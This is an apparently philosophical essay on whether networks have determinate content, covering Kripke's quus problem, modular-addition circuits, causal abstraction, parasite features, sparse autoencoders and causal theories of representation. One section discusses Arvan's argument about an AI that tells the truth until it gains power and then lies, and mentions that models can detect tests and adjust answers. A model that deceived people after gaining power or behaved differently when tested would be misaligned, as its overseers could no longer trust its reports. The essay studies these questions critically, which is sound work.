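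The table also doesn't determine how the rule extends to other numbers. "Add any two whole numbers and take the remainder" fits all 3,481 pairs, but so does a rule that gives the same answers up to 58 and gives 5 whenever either number is larger. Nothing in the network favors one rule over the other, because it looks up a separate learned vector for each number and has none for 60. A researcher who wanted to test it on 60 would first have to choose a vector. It seems best to say that there is no fact about which of these rules the network learned, and that this leaves no gap in our understanding of the network.

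The table also doesn't determine which numbers the inputs stand for. If *a* + *b* = *c* modulo 59, then 2*a* + 2*b* = 2*c* modulo 59, so the table is still a correct addition table if the input "1" stands for 2, "2" stands for 4 and "30" stands for 1. Any multiplier from 1 to 58 works, which gives 58 interpretations and a small, exact case of Putnam's permutation argument. The usual interpretation is the right one only because of how people use numerals. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of relabelling to compare neurons from different networks.

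### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks with the same table may also produce it by different methods. Zhong and colleagues describe two, both of which begin by placing each number on a circle:

$$a \mapsto (\cos wa, \sin wa), \qquad w = 2\pi k/59$$

Here *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing, and a network usually has several circles with different values of *k*. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the network's random starting weights determine which values it ends up using.

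In the *clock* method, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, the network adds the two angles and gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is highest when *c* is the sum. In the *pizza* method, the network averages the two points instead. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on *a* + *b*, so the network can work out the answer from the slice it falls in. The score becomes

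$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On a circle of 12, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Circles with other spacings compensate, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a network they classified as a clock still scored 100%.

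Later work disputes the division into two algorithms. McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of a single strategy, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates and the correct answer is the one that all the groups favour. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks and also found that the first layer of a "clock" model published by Zhong's team contained the same disc of averaged points as a pizza network. They conclude that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. Sager and colleagues still treat the pizza as a separate algorithm, but they did not find it in any of their own networks that grokked. The number of algorithms depends partly on how much detail has to match before two procedures count as the same, but there is a fact about which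 function a network computes however the algorithms are counted.

The method does give some reason to call certain outputs errors. In the pizza formula, the second factor always peaks at the true sum, so the network should go wrong only when the first factor is so small that something else swamps the signal. Describing the network as "addition with interference" then explains more than describing it as "a function with exceptions at these pairs". A sceptic can reply that the swamping is part of what the network does, and ask why it counts as interference. This is Warren's difficulty about normal conditions again. Lewis could answer that the simpler description is the right one, but then simplicity settles the matter, rather than the mechanism alone.

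With language models, the failures can be much larger. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested models on adding numbers longer than any in their training data. Accuracy was near perfect up to the trained length and collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from earlier work extended the range, but accuracy still collapsed eventually. Barman and colleagues think the quus problem predicts this. The results are good evidence that the models had not learned a procedure that works at any length. But Kripke's argument doesn't predict any behaviour, since it would apply just as well to a model that added thousand-digit numbers perfectly.

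### Arvan's argument that alignment is impossible

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, uses Goodman's and Kripke's problems to argue that nobody can reliably interpret or align a language model. In January 2025 Arvan gave a popular version of the argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. Compare "tell humans the truth" with "tell humans the truth until I gain power over humanity at exactly midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie". Every test before that date fits both. There are infinitely many such rivals, so according to Arvan no amount of testing or interpretability research could show that a model has learned the first. (The date has now passed, but Arvan could just choose a later one.)

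A model with fixed weights, a finite vocabulary and a limit on the length of its input can receive only finitely many inputs, so the argument is wrong to start from the claim that it could face uncountably many situations. There are still far too many inputs to test. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> prompts of just ten tokens. But because the number is finite, the model, like the small network, has a complete table from inputs to output probabilities, even if nobody could write it out.

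Arvan's two functions disagree about part of that table. A fixed model has no calendar of its own, so the date can affect its answers only through its input. Either the weights produce lies when the input indicates that the model has power over people, or they don't, and this is already a fact before anyone gives it such an input. The example therefore shows a lack of evidence, as in Goodman's riddle, and not a lack of fact. (If developers keep training the model, its later behaviour will also depend on what they do to it.)

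The evidence may be stronger than Arvan says. No finite set of tests logically excludes every rival hypothesis about a model, but our evidence that bread is nourishing doesn't logically exclude the possibility that it will turn poisonous next year either. If we can still know that bread is nourishing, the mere existence of rivals can't show that we know nothing about a model. Arvan also gives too little credit to interpretability research. The same weights process tested and untested inputs, so a discovery about how they work can be evidence about both. Current methods fall far short of a complete account of a large model, but that is a limitation of the methods and could change.

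Arvan further concludes that misalignment is always much more probable than alignment, because there are far more misaligned functions. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* shows the flaw in this kind of inference by pointing out that there are also many more ways for a network to fit its training data and fail on new data than to generalise, yet networks often generalise. In the experiments with addition modulo 31, there are 31<sup>384</sup> ways (a number with more than 570 digits) to fill in the pairs that the network did not train on, and only one of them is addition. The ordinary version of the network still got 99.8% of those pairs right. Training heavily favours some functions over others, so we can learn very little about which one it will find by counting them.

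This doesn't mean that training favours honesty. Saying what raters approve of is also a simple rule, and it is a far more plausible rival to honesty than telling the truth until a certain date and lying afterwards. Arvan also notes that models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their answers, which is a serious reason to distrust tests that doesn't depend on grue or quus.

The argument would also apply to people, since a friend who has always been honest might be someone who tells the truth only until she gains power. Arvan proposes controlling AI systems as societies control people, with police, military force and social pressure. But deterrence works only if its targets keep responding to penalties as they have in the past, and "fears punishment until January" fits their past behaviour just as well. If Arvan's argument were sound, it would undermine this proposal too. Kripke's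 stronger conclusion would not be specific to machines either, because his sceptic denied that there is a fact about what people mean.

### Ross on thought and physical processes

In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), the American philosopher James Ross argued that some human thinking is determinate in a way that no physical process can be. A calculator's behaviour over its whole life fits both addition and countless quus-like functions, and nothing else about the physical process determines which one it computes. Ross held that people, by contrast, really do add and reason by valid forms of inference, and that we can't coherently deny this because any argument against it relies on such inferences. He concluded that this sort of thinking is not a wholly physical process. If he is right, the network trained on addition modulo 59 doesn't really add, however good its answers are.

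Boghossian reached a related conclusion in 2015. He argued from the finitude problem that if facts about meaning are determinate, non-semantic facts do not fix them. His argument concerns semantic facts in general and does not depend on Ross's claim that thought is immaterial.

Ross's claim about human thought is harder to defend than it looks. As Boghossian pointed out in 1990, the sceptical argument relies only on features of content, not on what has the content, so it should apply to an immaterial thought as much as to a calculator. Calling the thought immaterial does not explain what makes it about plus rather than quus. Ross can say that we know we add even if we can't explain how, and the sceptic's conclusion is hard to believe. But his appeal to self-defeat supports a weaker conclusion than he needs. If your thought were indeterminate only between addition and a function that differs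 from it for numbers nobody could think about, every sum you did would come out the same. Ross would reply that validity concerns every possible case. The sceptic would then have to concede something about validity, though perhaps not that all reasoning collapses.

The claim about physical processes may also be too strong. Ross's view is well supported if we consider only the process itself, because the addition network's outputs and internal workings did not determine which outputs were errors or which numbers the inputs stood for. But a physical system also has causes, surroundings and a history. If some combination of these can fix content, a physical process can be determinate, in a brain or in a network. Some philosophers doubt that they can and appeal to conscious experience instead, which might again separate people from machines.

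## Is there one algorithm that a network runs?

The clock and the pizza are two methods for producing the same table, and asking which one a network uses assumes that there is a fact to find. Two philosophers have challenged this assumption for physical systems in general. In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every simple computation, and in 1992 John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running a word processor. If they were right, a network would run every algorithm, so nobody could work out what its states represent from the algorithm it runs.

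### Can a rock run a program?

Suppose that an object implements a computation whenever we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that the two sequences match. A traffic-light controller goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A rock warming in the sun is never in exactly the same state twice, so it passes through four different states over the same period. If we pair the first and last of these with red, the second with green and the third with amber, the rock goes through the same sequence as the controller. We can do this for any program that runs through a fixed sequence of states.

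The philosopher David Chalmers replied that this pairing covers only what the rock happened to do. If the controller has a pedestrian button, it would have turned red early if somebody had pressed the button, but the pairing gives the rock no counterpart to this. Chalmers also required that the computation's state have several components, that each component correspond to a separate part of the object, and that the parts affect one another as the components do. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask whether this reply is enough in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. It seems to be enough for rocks. For networks, the answer depends on what counts as a part and which pairings are allowed, and researchers can run the relevant experiments on networks.

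### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction turns Chalmers's idea into a test. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from earlier ones. A network already has this form, with activations as its variables. An intervention overrides one of the rules and holds its variable at a chosen value. The algorithm *H* is a causal abstraction of the network *L* if some translation τ, from the network's states to the algorithm's, satisfies

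$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention *i* under consideration, where ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. In other words, you get the same result whether you intervene on the network, let it run and then translate, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm.

In the simplest case, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of units. This is rare in trained networks, which tend to spread several pieces of information over the same units. Researchers therefore first recode the activations with an *alignment map* φ, which can be any invertible function, such as a rotation of the activation space. Because φ is invertible, the recoding loses no information, and researchers can change the recoded activations and then map the change back to the original ones.

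Suppose that φ(*h*) = (*u*, *r*), where *u* holds the coordinates assigned to one of the algorithm's variables and *r* holds the rest. The researcher runs the network on a base input *b* and a source input *s*, and then builds a hybrid activation:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}(u_s, r_b)$$

She replaces the base activation with *h*′ and lets the network finish. She also runs the algorithm on *b*, with the variable set to the value it takes on *s*. This is an *interchange intervention*, and *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm then give the same output. Usually, an optimiser adjusts φ to maximise this accuracy. A high score therefore means that *some* map of the permitted kind makes the network match the algorithm.

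There may be many ways to map a given algorithm onto a given network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this alignment is not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement between the two under interventions does not determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

### Two circuits for one task

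Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs match. They match if both pairs contain identical objects or both contain different ones. For example, a pair of diamonds matches a pair of smiling faces, and a pair of unlike shapes matches a pair of unlike faces. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it.

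Let each object be 0 or 1, so an input is a list of four digits. One circuit stores whether the first two digits match in one slot and whether the last two match in a second slot, and outputs 1 if these two values are equal. Another circuit also stores whether the first two digits match, but its second slot holds the overall answer, which it computes directly from all four digits and copies to the output.

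Now give both circuits the input (1,1,1,0), in which the first pair is the same and the second is different. The first circuit stores 1 and 0, which are unequal, so it outputs 0. The other circuit stores 1 for the first pair and 0 for the overall answer, and also outputs 0. The two slots hold the same values in both circuits, so a recording of this run would not reveal which circuit produced it. The input (1,0,1,0) does separate them:

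| Input | First circuit stores | Second circuit stores | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,1,0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,1,1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,1,0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

A simple recoding turns one circuit into the other. It keeps the first slot and replaces the second with 1 if the two slots are equal and 0 otherwise. In the last row, this changes the second circuit's "0, 1" to "0, 0", which is what the first circuit stores, and it works for the other rows too. Applying the recoding twice restores the original values, so it is invertible.

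It also passes the interchange test. With (1,1,1,0) as the base and (1,0,1,0) as the source, swapping in the source's value for "the first pair is the same" would make the first circuit hold 0 and 0, and output 1. In the second circuit, the base run stores "1, 0", which stays "1, 0" when recoded. Replacing the first value with the source's 0 gives "0, 0", which decodes to "0, 1", and the circuit outputs 1, as the first circuit would. The outputs also match for every other interchange, so by this test the second circuit runs the first circuit's algorithm.

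Most people would say, with good reason, that the second circuit doesn't represent "the second pair is the same". Flipping its first slot never changes its output, whereas flipping either slot of the first circuit always does. The recoded edit had an effect only because it also altered the second slot. Whether the second circuit represents this content depends on which of these facts matters. Neither slot carries the information on its own, but the two together do. Geiger and colleagues note that any vehicles for such contents in a circuit like this are very abstract, and that we would have to pick them out by the operations that put the circuit into the relevant condition.

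### Any network, any algorithm

This recoding was easy to state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an infinite one, as finite strings of text do.
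2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give every variable in the algorithm a unit of its own and leave at least one spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

These assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption is almost certain to hold for an untrained transformer if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

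Roughly, the proof works by having the map do the algorithm's computation. Because an activation identifies the input that produced it, a map of unlimited complexity can recover the input, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable, and write that value into one of the recoded coordinates. After an interchange, the inverse map must turn the edited coordinates back into an activation. The third assumption guarantees that some activation yields the output the algorithm specifies, so the inverse map can return that one.

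Geiger and colleagues describe this as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, and it seems to avoid Chalmers's reply, since the matched variables are separate and respond correctly to interventions. But it is weaker than the claim about the rock in that the algorithm must already give the right outputs for the network's task, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network trained to add is also playing chess. It also covers only interventions that use values some input could produce. Still, it implies that, without restrictions on the map, we cannot use causal abstraction to determine *how* a network performs a task.

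Sutter and colleagues then tried to find such maps in practice. In one task, a language model had to continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The candidate algorithm first works out the order in which the names recur, then uses it to choose a name. The models were from Pythia, a family of open language models, and had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the larger ones learned the task. But with a non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. In the largest model, a powerful map scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model only started getting the task right at around step 3,000. The score for a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance. On the task with two pairs, a small network with random weights scored over 80%.

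The theorem does not cover these random models, because they do not satisfy the fifth assumption. The results show that an optimiser can build a solution to the task into the map, so a high score is weak evidence about the network.

The maps worked on new examples of the same kind, but their accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. This suggests that the maps captured something about particular names rather than a general way of tracking who gave what to whom.

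### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether these problems come only from overly powerful maps, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their first example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This function can be built from simpler operations in many ways. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check whether either the first input alone or the second input alone is 1.

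Méloux and colleagues first listed every part of the network that could compute the function on its own, and found 85 of these circuits. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label the units as logical operations that were consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 labelings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that matched an algorithm's variables with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

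Larger networks had more explanations. As hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four functions.

These counts mix two different cases. A network may contain two independent circuits that are each enough to produce the answer, in which case both are really there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this *overdetermination* and distinguishes it from *underspecification*, where many descriptions fit because the test is too weak. The paper proposes addressing underspecification by restricting the explanations researchers allow, and overdetermination by testing the system further, usually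 with more targeted interventions.

The different labels for a single circuit are more troubling than the number of circuits, but some of them may be artefacts of the method. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. A researcher who has to divide these values into "off" and "on" can put the cut below 0.5 and call the unit an "or", or put it above 0.5 and call it an "and". The unit is better described as counting how many inputs are on, and the two labels compete only because the method allows each unit just two values. Nobody has shown that all of the 45,543 are artefacts of this sort.

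### Features the network does not use

The theorem does not apply if the maps must be linear, but linear maps still allow matches that seem plainly wrong. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The model is given an extra unit that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but connects to nothing later in the model, so its behavior stays the same. A linear map can have a coordinate that combines this idle unit with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping that coordinate between "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" can change the verb from "is" to "are". The model then appears to use the subject's gender to choose the verb's number, although it never does.

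They call the combination a *parasite feature*. It needs one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output, but the two directions can be unrelated. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that if the groups are far enough apart and compact enough, some invertible linear map combines the two directions into a feature that passes the test. A similar theorem holds for rotations alone, under stricter conditions.

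Real models have suitable directions without anyone adding a unit. In a billion-parameter version of Pythia, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates made gender appear to control whether a verb was singular or plural. That result is implausible, but a similar one could more easily mislead. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that the language model Llama 3.1 8B might do the same. Using the same kind of map, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent the carried one. Replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, changed the model's answer from 91 to 81.

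Removing the two dimensions containing this feature, however, only lowered the model's accuracy on the sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model had not been using those dimensions, though not quite proof, because a model may compensate for a missing part. A second check supported the same conclusion, since the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the corresponding directions could be lined up.

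This result extends a dispute over *interpretability illusions*. Makelov and colleagues described interventions that work by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that such interventions are not necessarily unfaithful to the model and can still be useful for predicting and controlling it. Both points seem right. A parasite feature lets a researcher control the output, but this doesn't mean the model uses that feature when nobody is intervening.

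The same gap matters for the truth direction, since a parasite feature could also separate true statements from false ones and steer the model's answers. A researcher would also need Harding's removal test to show that the model *uses* the information.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Other researchers do not start from a proposed algorithm. They try to find all of a network's features at once using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

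$$h \approx \sum_i z_i e_i$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is a direction in the dictionary, and *z<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly that direction is active, which is zero for most directions. If a model has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should learn roughly the same dictionary.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data often learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted two features as shared if they pointed in nearly the same direction. Only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, and 42% in a small Pythia model with a smaller dictionary. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so we can't dismiss them as noise. Stability also depends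 heavily on how many features can be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the limit was 64, and almost none were when it was 256.

Since the language model is the same each time, this variation comes from the autoencoders. There may be a true dictionary that they are bad at finding. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a more interesting explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation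 space each time.

This is like two surveyors laying differently angled grids over the same field. The field has a definite location, but there may be no fact about which way its axes point. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, some questions about a model's features have determinate answers, and others are only about which coordinates we use to describe the model.

### Which restrictions track a fact?

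Without restrictions, a network matches far too many algorithms. Researchers have proposed several ways to narrow them down. Some rely on facts about the network, while others mainly reflect what researchers want an explanation to look like.

Requiring *linear maps* has some basis in how networks work. A unit's weighted sum can read a linear direction in a single step, while a complicated encoding would take more computation to undo. The requirement also separates the two circuits above, since no linear map can perform that recoding. But networks need not encode everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks trained to repeat sequences, which stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. (Researchers once thought that a network trained on the board game Othello was another exception.) Sutter and colleagues got results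 that make linear maps look better than the alternatives, but they admit that they cannot formally justify this impression. Requiring linearity as a general rule is a preference, and it reflects a fact about a network only where someone has shown that the later layers read the information linearly.

*Simplicity* does worse. It did not single out one explanation even in the tiny networks, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask why one additional unit should rule out a different account. A deeper problem is that a slightly wrong algorithm may be simpler than a perfectly accurate one. Suppose a network performs the task with two pairs but mistakes one particular unlike pair for a like one. The circuit above matches the network almost perfectly, and a circuit with a built-in exception matches it exactly. We can say that the network misrepresents that pair only if we prefer the less accurate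 circuit, and Geiger and colleagues concede that misrepresentation seems to depend on such preferences. We face the same choice when we decide whether a network adds with nine mistakes or computes something else without error.

Simplicity can still be good evidence. If training tends to find compact solutions, a compact hypothesis is more likely to be right. But this assumes there is already a fact about which algorithm the network runs.

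*Natural vehicles* come closer to supplying it. On this proposal, an algorithm counts only if its variables correspond to parts that the network itself uses. The two circuits differ in this respect regardless of anyone's interests, because one reads both slots and the other ignores one of them. The carried one failed a similar test when removing it made almost no difference. But there is no agreed list of the parts of a large model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there is no one true way to divide a network up, since complex systems have mechanisms at several levels and which one matters depends on what we want to explain. They are probably right about levels, but it doesn't follow that every account within a level is equally good. A biologist can say both that a heart pumps blood and that its cells contract, because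 these describe different levels, whereas the two circuits are rival accounts at the same level.

Geiger and colleagues put most weight on *predicting behaviour on new inputs*. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces, and we think she does it by comparing two judgments of sameness. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should be able to do the task with arrows. If she can't, we were wrong about her method, or at least about how general it was. We have the same kind of reason to doubt a map that fails on unfamiliar names. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models would do on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

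This does restore a fact, because whether an algorithm predicts a network's behaviour does not depend on whether we like the algorithm. Our interests still determine which new inputs we try, however, and the test can't distinguish two algorithms that agree on every possible input, as the two circuits do, unless we also look at what happens after further training. If someone trained a new component to recognise whether two arrows match and connected it to the second slot, the rest of the first circuit would work straight away, but the rest of the second would not, because its second slot is supposed to hold the overall answer.

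Geiger and colleagues nevertheless keep the permissive definition, under which even a wildly contrived map counts as an implementation, but they say that most such implementations explain very little. Someone else might reserve the word "implement" for the ones that explain something. The disagreement is mostly about the word, as long as both sides agree about which descriptions stay accurate on new inputs and which parts the network uses. There are facts about both matters, and in the cases above they rule out most of the absurd matches. Several algorithms may still fit those facts for a large model, though no one has counted how many.

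Even if only one algorithm remained, we would still need to establish what its variables represent. In the example with faces, a stored value means "these two have the same expression" only because Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs stand for faces. The truth direction raises the same difficulty, because two algorithms that differ only in calling a variable "true" or "widely believed" are identical as causal models. The way the model computes that variable might favour one name, but we would then have to justify the names of the earlier variables, and the justification would eventually have to mention something outside the network.

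## Can causes fix what a state represents?

A photograph of Judy looks equally like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Dennis Stampe drew attention to cases like this in 1977 and helped start a family of theories on which a state of a mind or machine also gets its content from its causes. Such a theory would easily rule out the permuted lists of contents, because cats activate the cat unit and cherries don't. But a state has many causes, and the theory has to specify which of them determine its content.

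### Flies, bees and retinas

A simple causal theory says that a state represents whatever causes it, which leaves no room for error. Suppose a toad has a brain state, F, that makes it shoot out its tongue. Flies set off F, and at dusk bees sometimes do too. We would like to say that F represents flies, and that the toad is mistaken when a bee sets it off. But since both flies and bees cause F, the theory implies that F represents *fly or bee*, so the toad is right. Any other cause that ought to count as a mistake can be added to the content with an "or" in the same way. Jerry Fodor named this the *disjunction problem*.

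In 1981, the American philosopher Fred Dretske offered a theory based on information. On Dretske's definition, F carries the information that *p* only if

$$P(p \mid F) = 1$$

given suitable background conditions. This is much stricter than mutual information, which requires only that F reduce uncertainty. It also rules out error, since a state that carries the information that there is a fly never occurs without one. Dretske therefore tied content to a learning period. A teacher trains the learner until only flies set off F, and F keeps that content afterwards, so a bee that sets it off later causes a mistake.

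Fodor objected that there is no clear moment when learning stops. This objection is fair for children but weaker for networks, whose developers stop training on a particular day. Fodor's other objection applies to both. Even if no bee appeared during training, a bee that appeared just before the end would have set off F, so we could equally say that the learner acquired the content *fly or bee*. One can answer that the teacher would have corrected the response, but then the content depends on the purpose of the training as well as on what causes F.

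Counting only causes that operate in normal conditions doesn't help much. In good light, perhaps only flies set off F. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, F might then represent *fly in good light*, and we would still need a reason to think it keeps the same content after dark.

Now suppose there are no bees. A fly reflects light, the light forms a small dark moving patch on the toad's retina, and signals from the retina cause F. The fly, its image and the retinal pattern all cause F, so a causal account must explain why F represents the fly rather than the other two. This is the *distance problem*. Requiring good light doesn't solve it, because the retinal pattern is there in good light too. Dretske's standard even favours the wrong answer, because F is better evidence of the retinal pattern than of the fly. A pellet dragged past the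 toad produces the pattern when there is no fly.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, first published in 1987, starts from the idea that bees set off F only because flies do. F represents flies if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that flies cause F.
2. Anything else that causes F depends on this law. If flies stopped causing F, the other things would stop too, but flies would go on causing F if the other things stopped.
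3. The dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how the connections arose.

Suppose we altered the toad so that flies no longer set off F. Bees would no longer set it off either, since they did so by looking like flies. If the toad instead learned to tell bees from flies, bees would stop setting off F but flies would still do so. The effect of bees on F therefore depends on the effect of flies, but not the reverse, so F represents flies and a bee that sets it off causes a mistake. The condition about time excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell came to make them salivate only because food already did, but salivation doesn't represent food.

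This answer to the disjunction problem works only if the toad could learn to tell the two insects apart. If a bee looks exactly like a fly to any toad, breaking the connection between F and either insect also breaks F's connection to the other. Each connection then depends on the other, and F represents neither insect. People were once in this position with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals they could not tell apart and called "jade".

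Critics also ask why the dependence should hold. F is a pattern of firing neurons, and a bee can trigger it by ordinary physical means. Saying that bees trigger it because the toad mistakes them for flies assumes that F is about flies, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

An electrode can also trigger F without flies being involved, so almost any brain state would fail the condition on other causes. Researchers routinely intervene on networks in the same way. Marks and Tegmark, for example, triggered the "true" response by adding a vector to the activations. Fodor could count only causes that arrive through the senses, or through a network's input. That seems reasonable, but it is an extra restriction that needs its own justification.

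The theory does much worse with the distance problem, which Fodor discussed in 1990. Suppose flies affect F through a single retinal pattern, R. If flies changed their appearance, they would stop causing F, but R would still cause it. If R stopped causing F, flies would stop causing it too. The connection with flies therefore depends on the connection with R, and not the reverse, so F represents R. But real flies produce many retinal patterns, as well as sounds. Flies can go on causing F after any one pattern stops causing it, and each pattern can go on causing F after flies change their appearance. None of these connections is the one the others depend on, so on Fodor's theory F has no content.

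### From Denver to an activation

A language model trained only on text has never encountered a cat, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that it is still causally connected to cats, because cats cause people to write about them and this text shapes the model's activations. They add that a causal theory should allow for less direct connections. A fall in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and a storm, so the barometer can represent a storm that did not cause the reading. Both points are correct and make it easy to connect a model to the world, but they make the distance problem worse, because every link in a long causal chain is another candidate for what the model's state represents.

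Consider the statement "The city of Denver is in the United States". Denver is there, people come to believe it, and they write it down. Developers split their text into tokens and train a model on it. Later a user types the statement, and the tokens produce an activation far along the truth direction. Each link suggests a different content for this high reading:

| Link | Candidate content | What would separate it from the next link |
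|---|---|---|
| World | The statement is true | Everyone makes the same mistake |
| Writers | People believe the statement | People write what they do not believe |
| Text | Texts assert the statement | The user rewords or translates it |
| Tokens | The input is one of certain strings | A researcher edits the activations directly |

Researchers can easily test the connection with the tokens by rewording or translating the statement. If the reading stays high, it does not depend on a single string. The state may still represent *one of these many strings*, as F might represent any of a long list of retinal patterns.

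Changing the input can't vary the earlier links while holding the later ones fixed. Once the weights are fixed, the tokens determine the activation. If Colorado left the United States tomorrow, the statement would become false, but a model with the same weights would still give the same reading. Researchers can choose statements for which the links already differ, such as the goldfish myth, but the results wouldn't settle whether the exceptions are errors.

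Researchers could learn more by training a second model on text altered so that every document puts Denver in Vietnam. The second model would very probably treat that falsehood as the original model treats the truth. Retraining would then have broken the connection between truth and the reading but kept the one between text and the reading. It could not do the reverse for a fact about Denver, because such a fact reaches the model only through text. If we allow retraining as a way of breaking a connection, Fodor's test therefore favours *texts assert this* over *this is true*. But Fodor's own condition concerns connections that hold now, and those begin with the tokens. Since many strings produce a high reading, this stricter version gives the direction no determinate content, the same problem that the fly's many retinal patterns raise. It doesn't support *a rater would approve this* either,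 because raters' past judgments shaped the weights but no rater's judgment causes the activation.

This does not show that the direction fails to represent truth. The same reasoning implies that people can't think about flies, which is a good reason to reject the theory. A defender might instead say that F represents the fly because the fly is the common cause of all those patterns and sounds. Texts about Denver in many languages also have a common cause, the city's location. But texts that repeat the goldfish myth share a belief and no corresponding fact, so looking for a common cause seems to favour *widely believed* over *true*.

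Arithmetic might change this. Nobody has written down most of the possible sums of two 12-digit numbers, or has any belief about them. If a direction separated true sums of this sort from false ones, records of what people had asserted about those sums could not explain it. That would be much better evidence for truth than any number of statements about cities. (It would not exclude *a careful person would accept this*, and one would have to check that it was the same direction, since Poulis and colleagues found that the direction varies with the task.)

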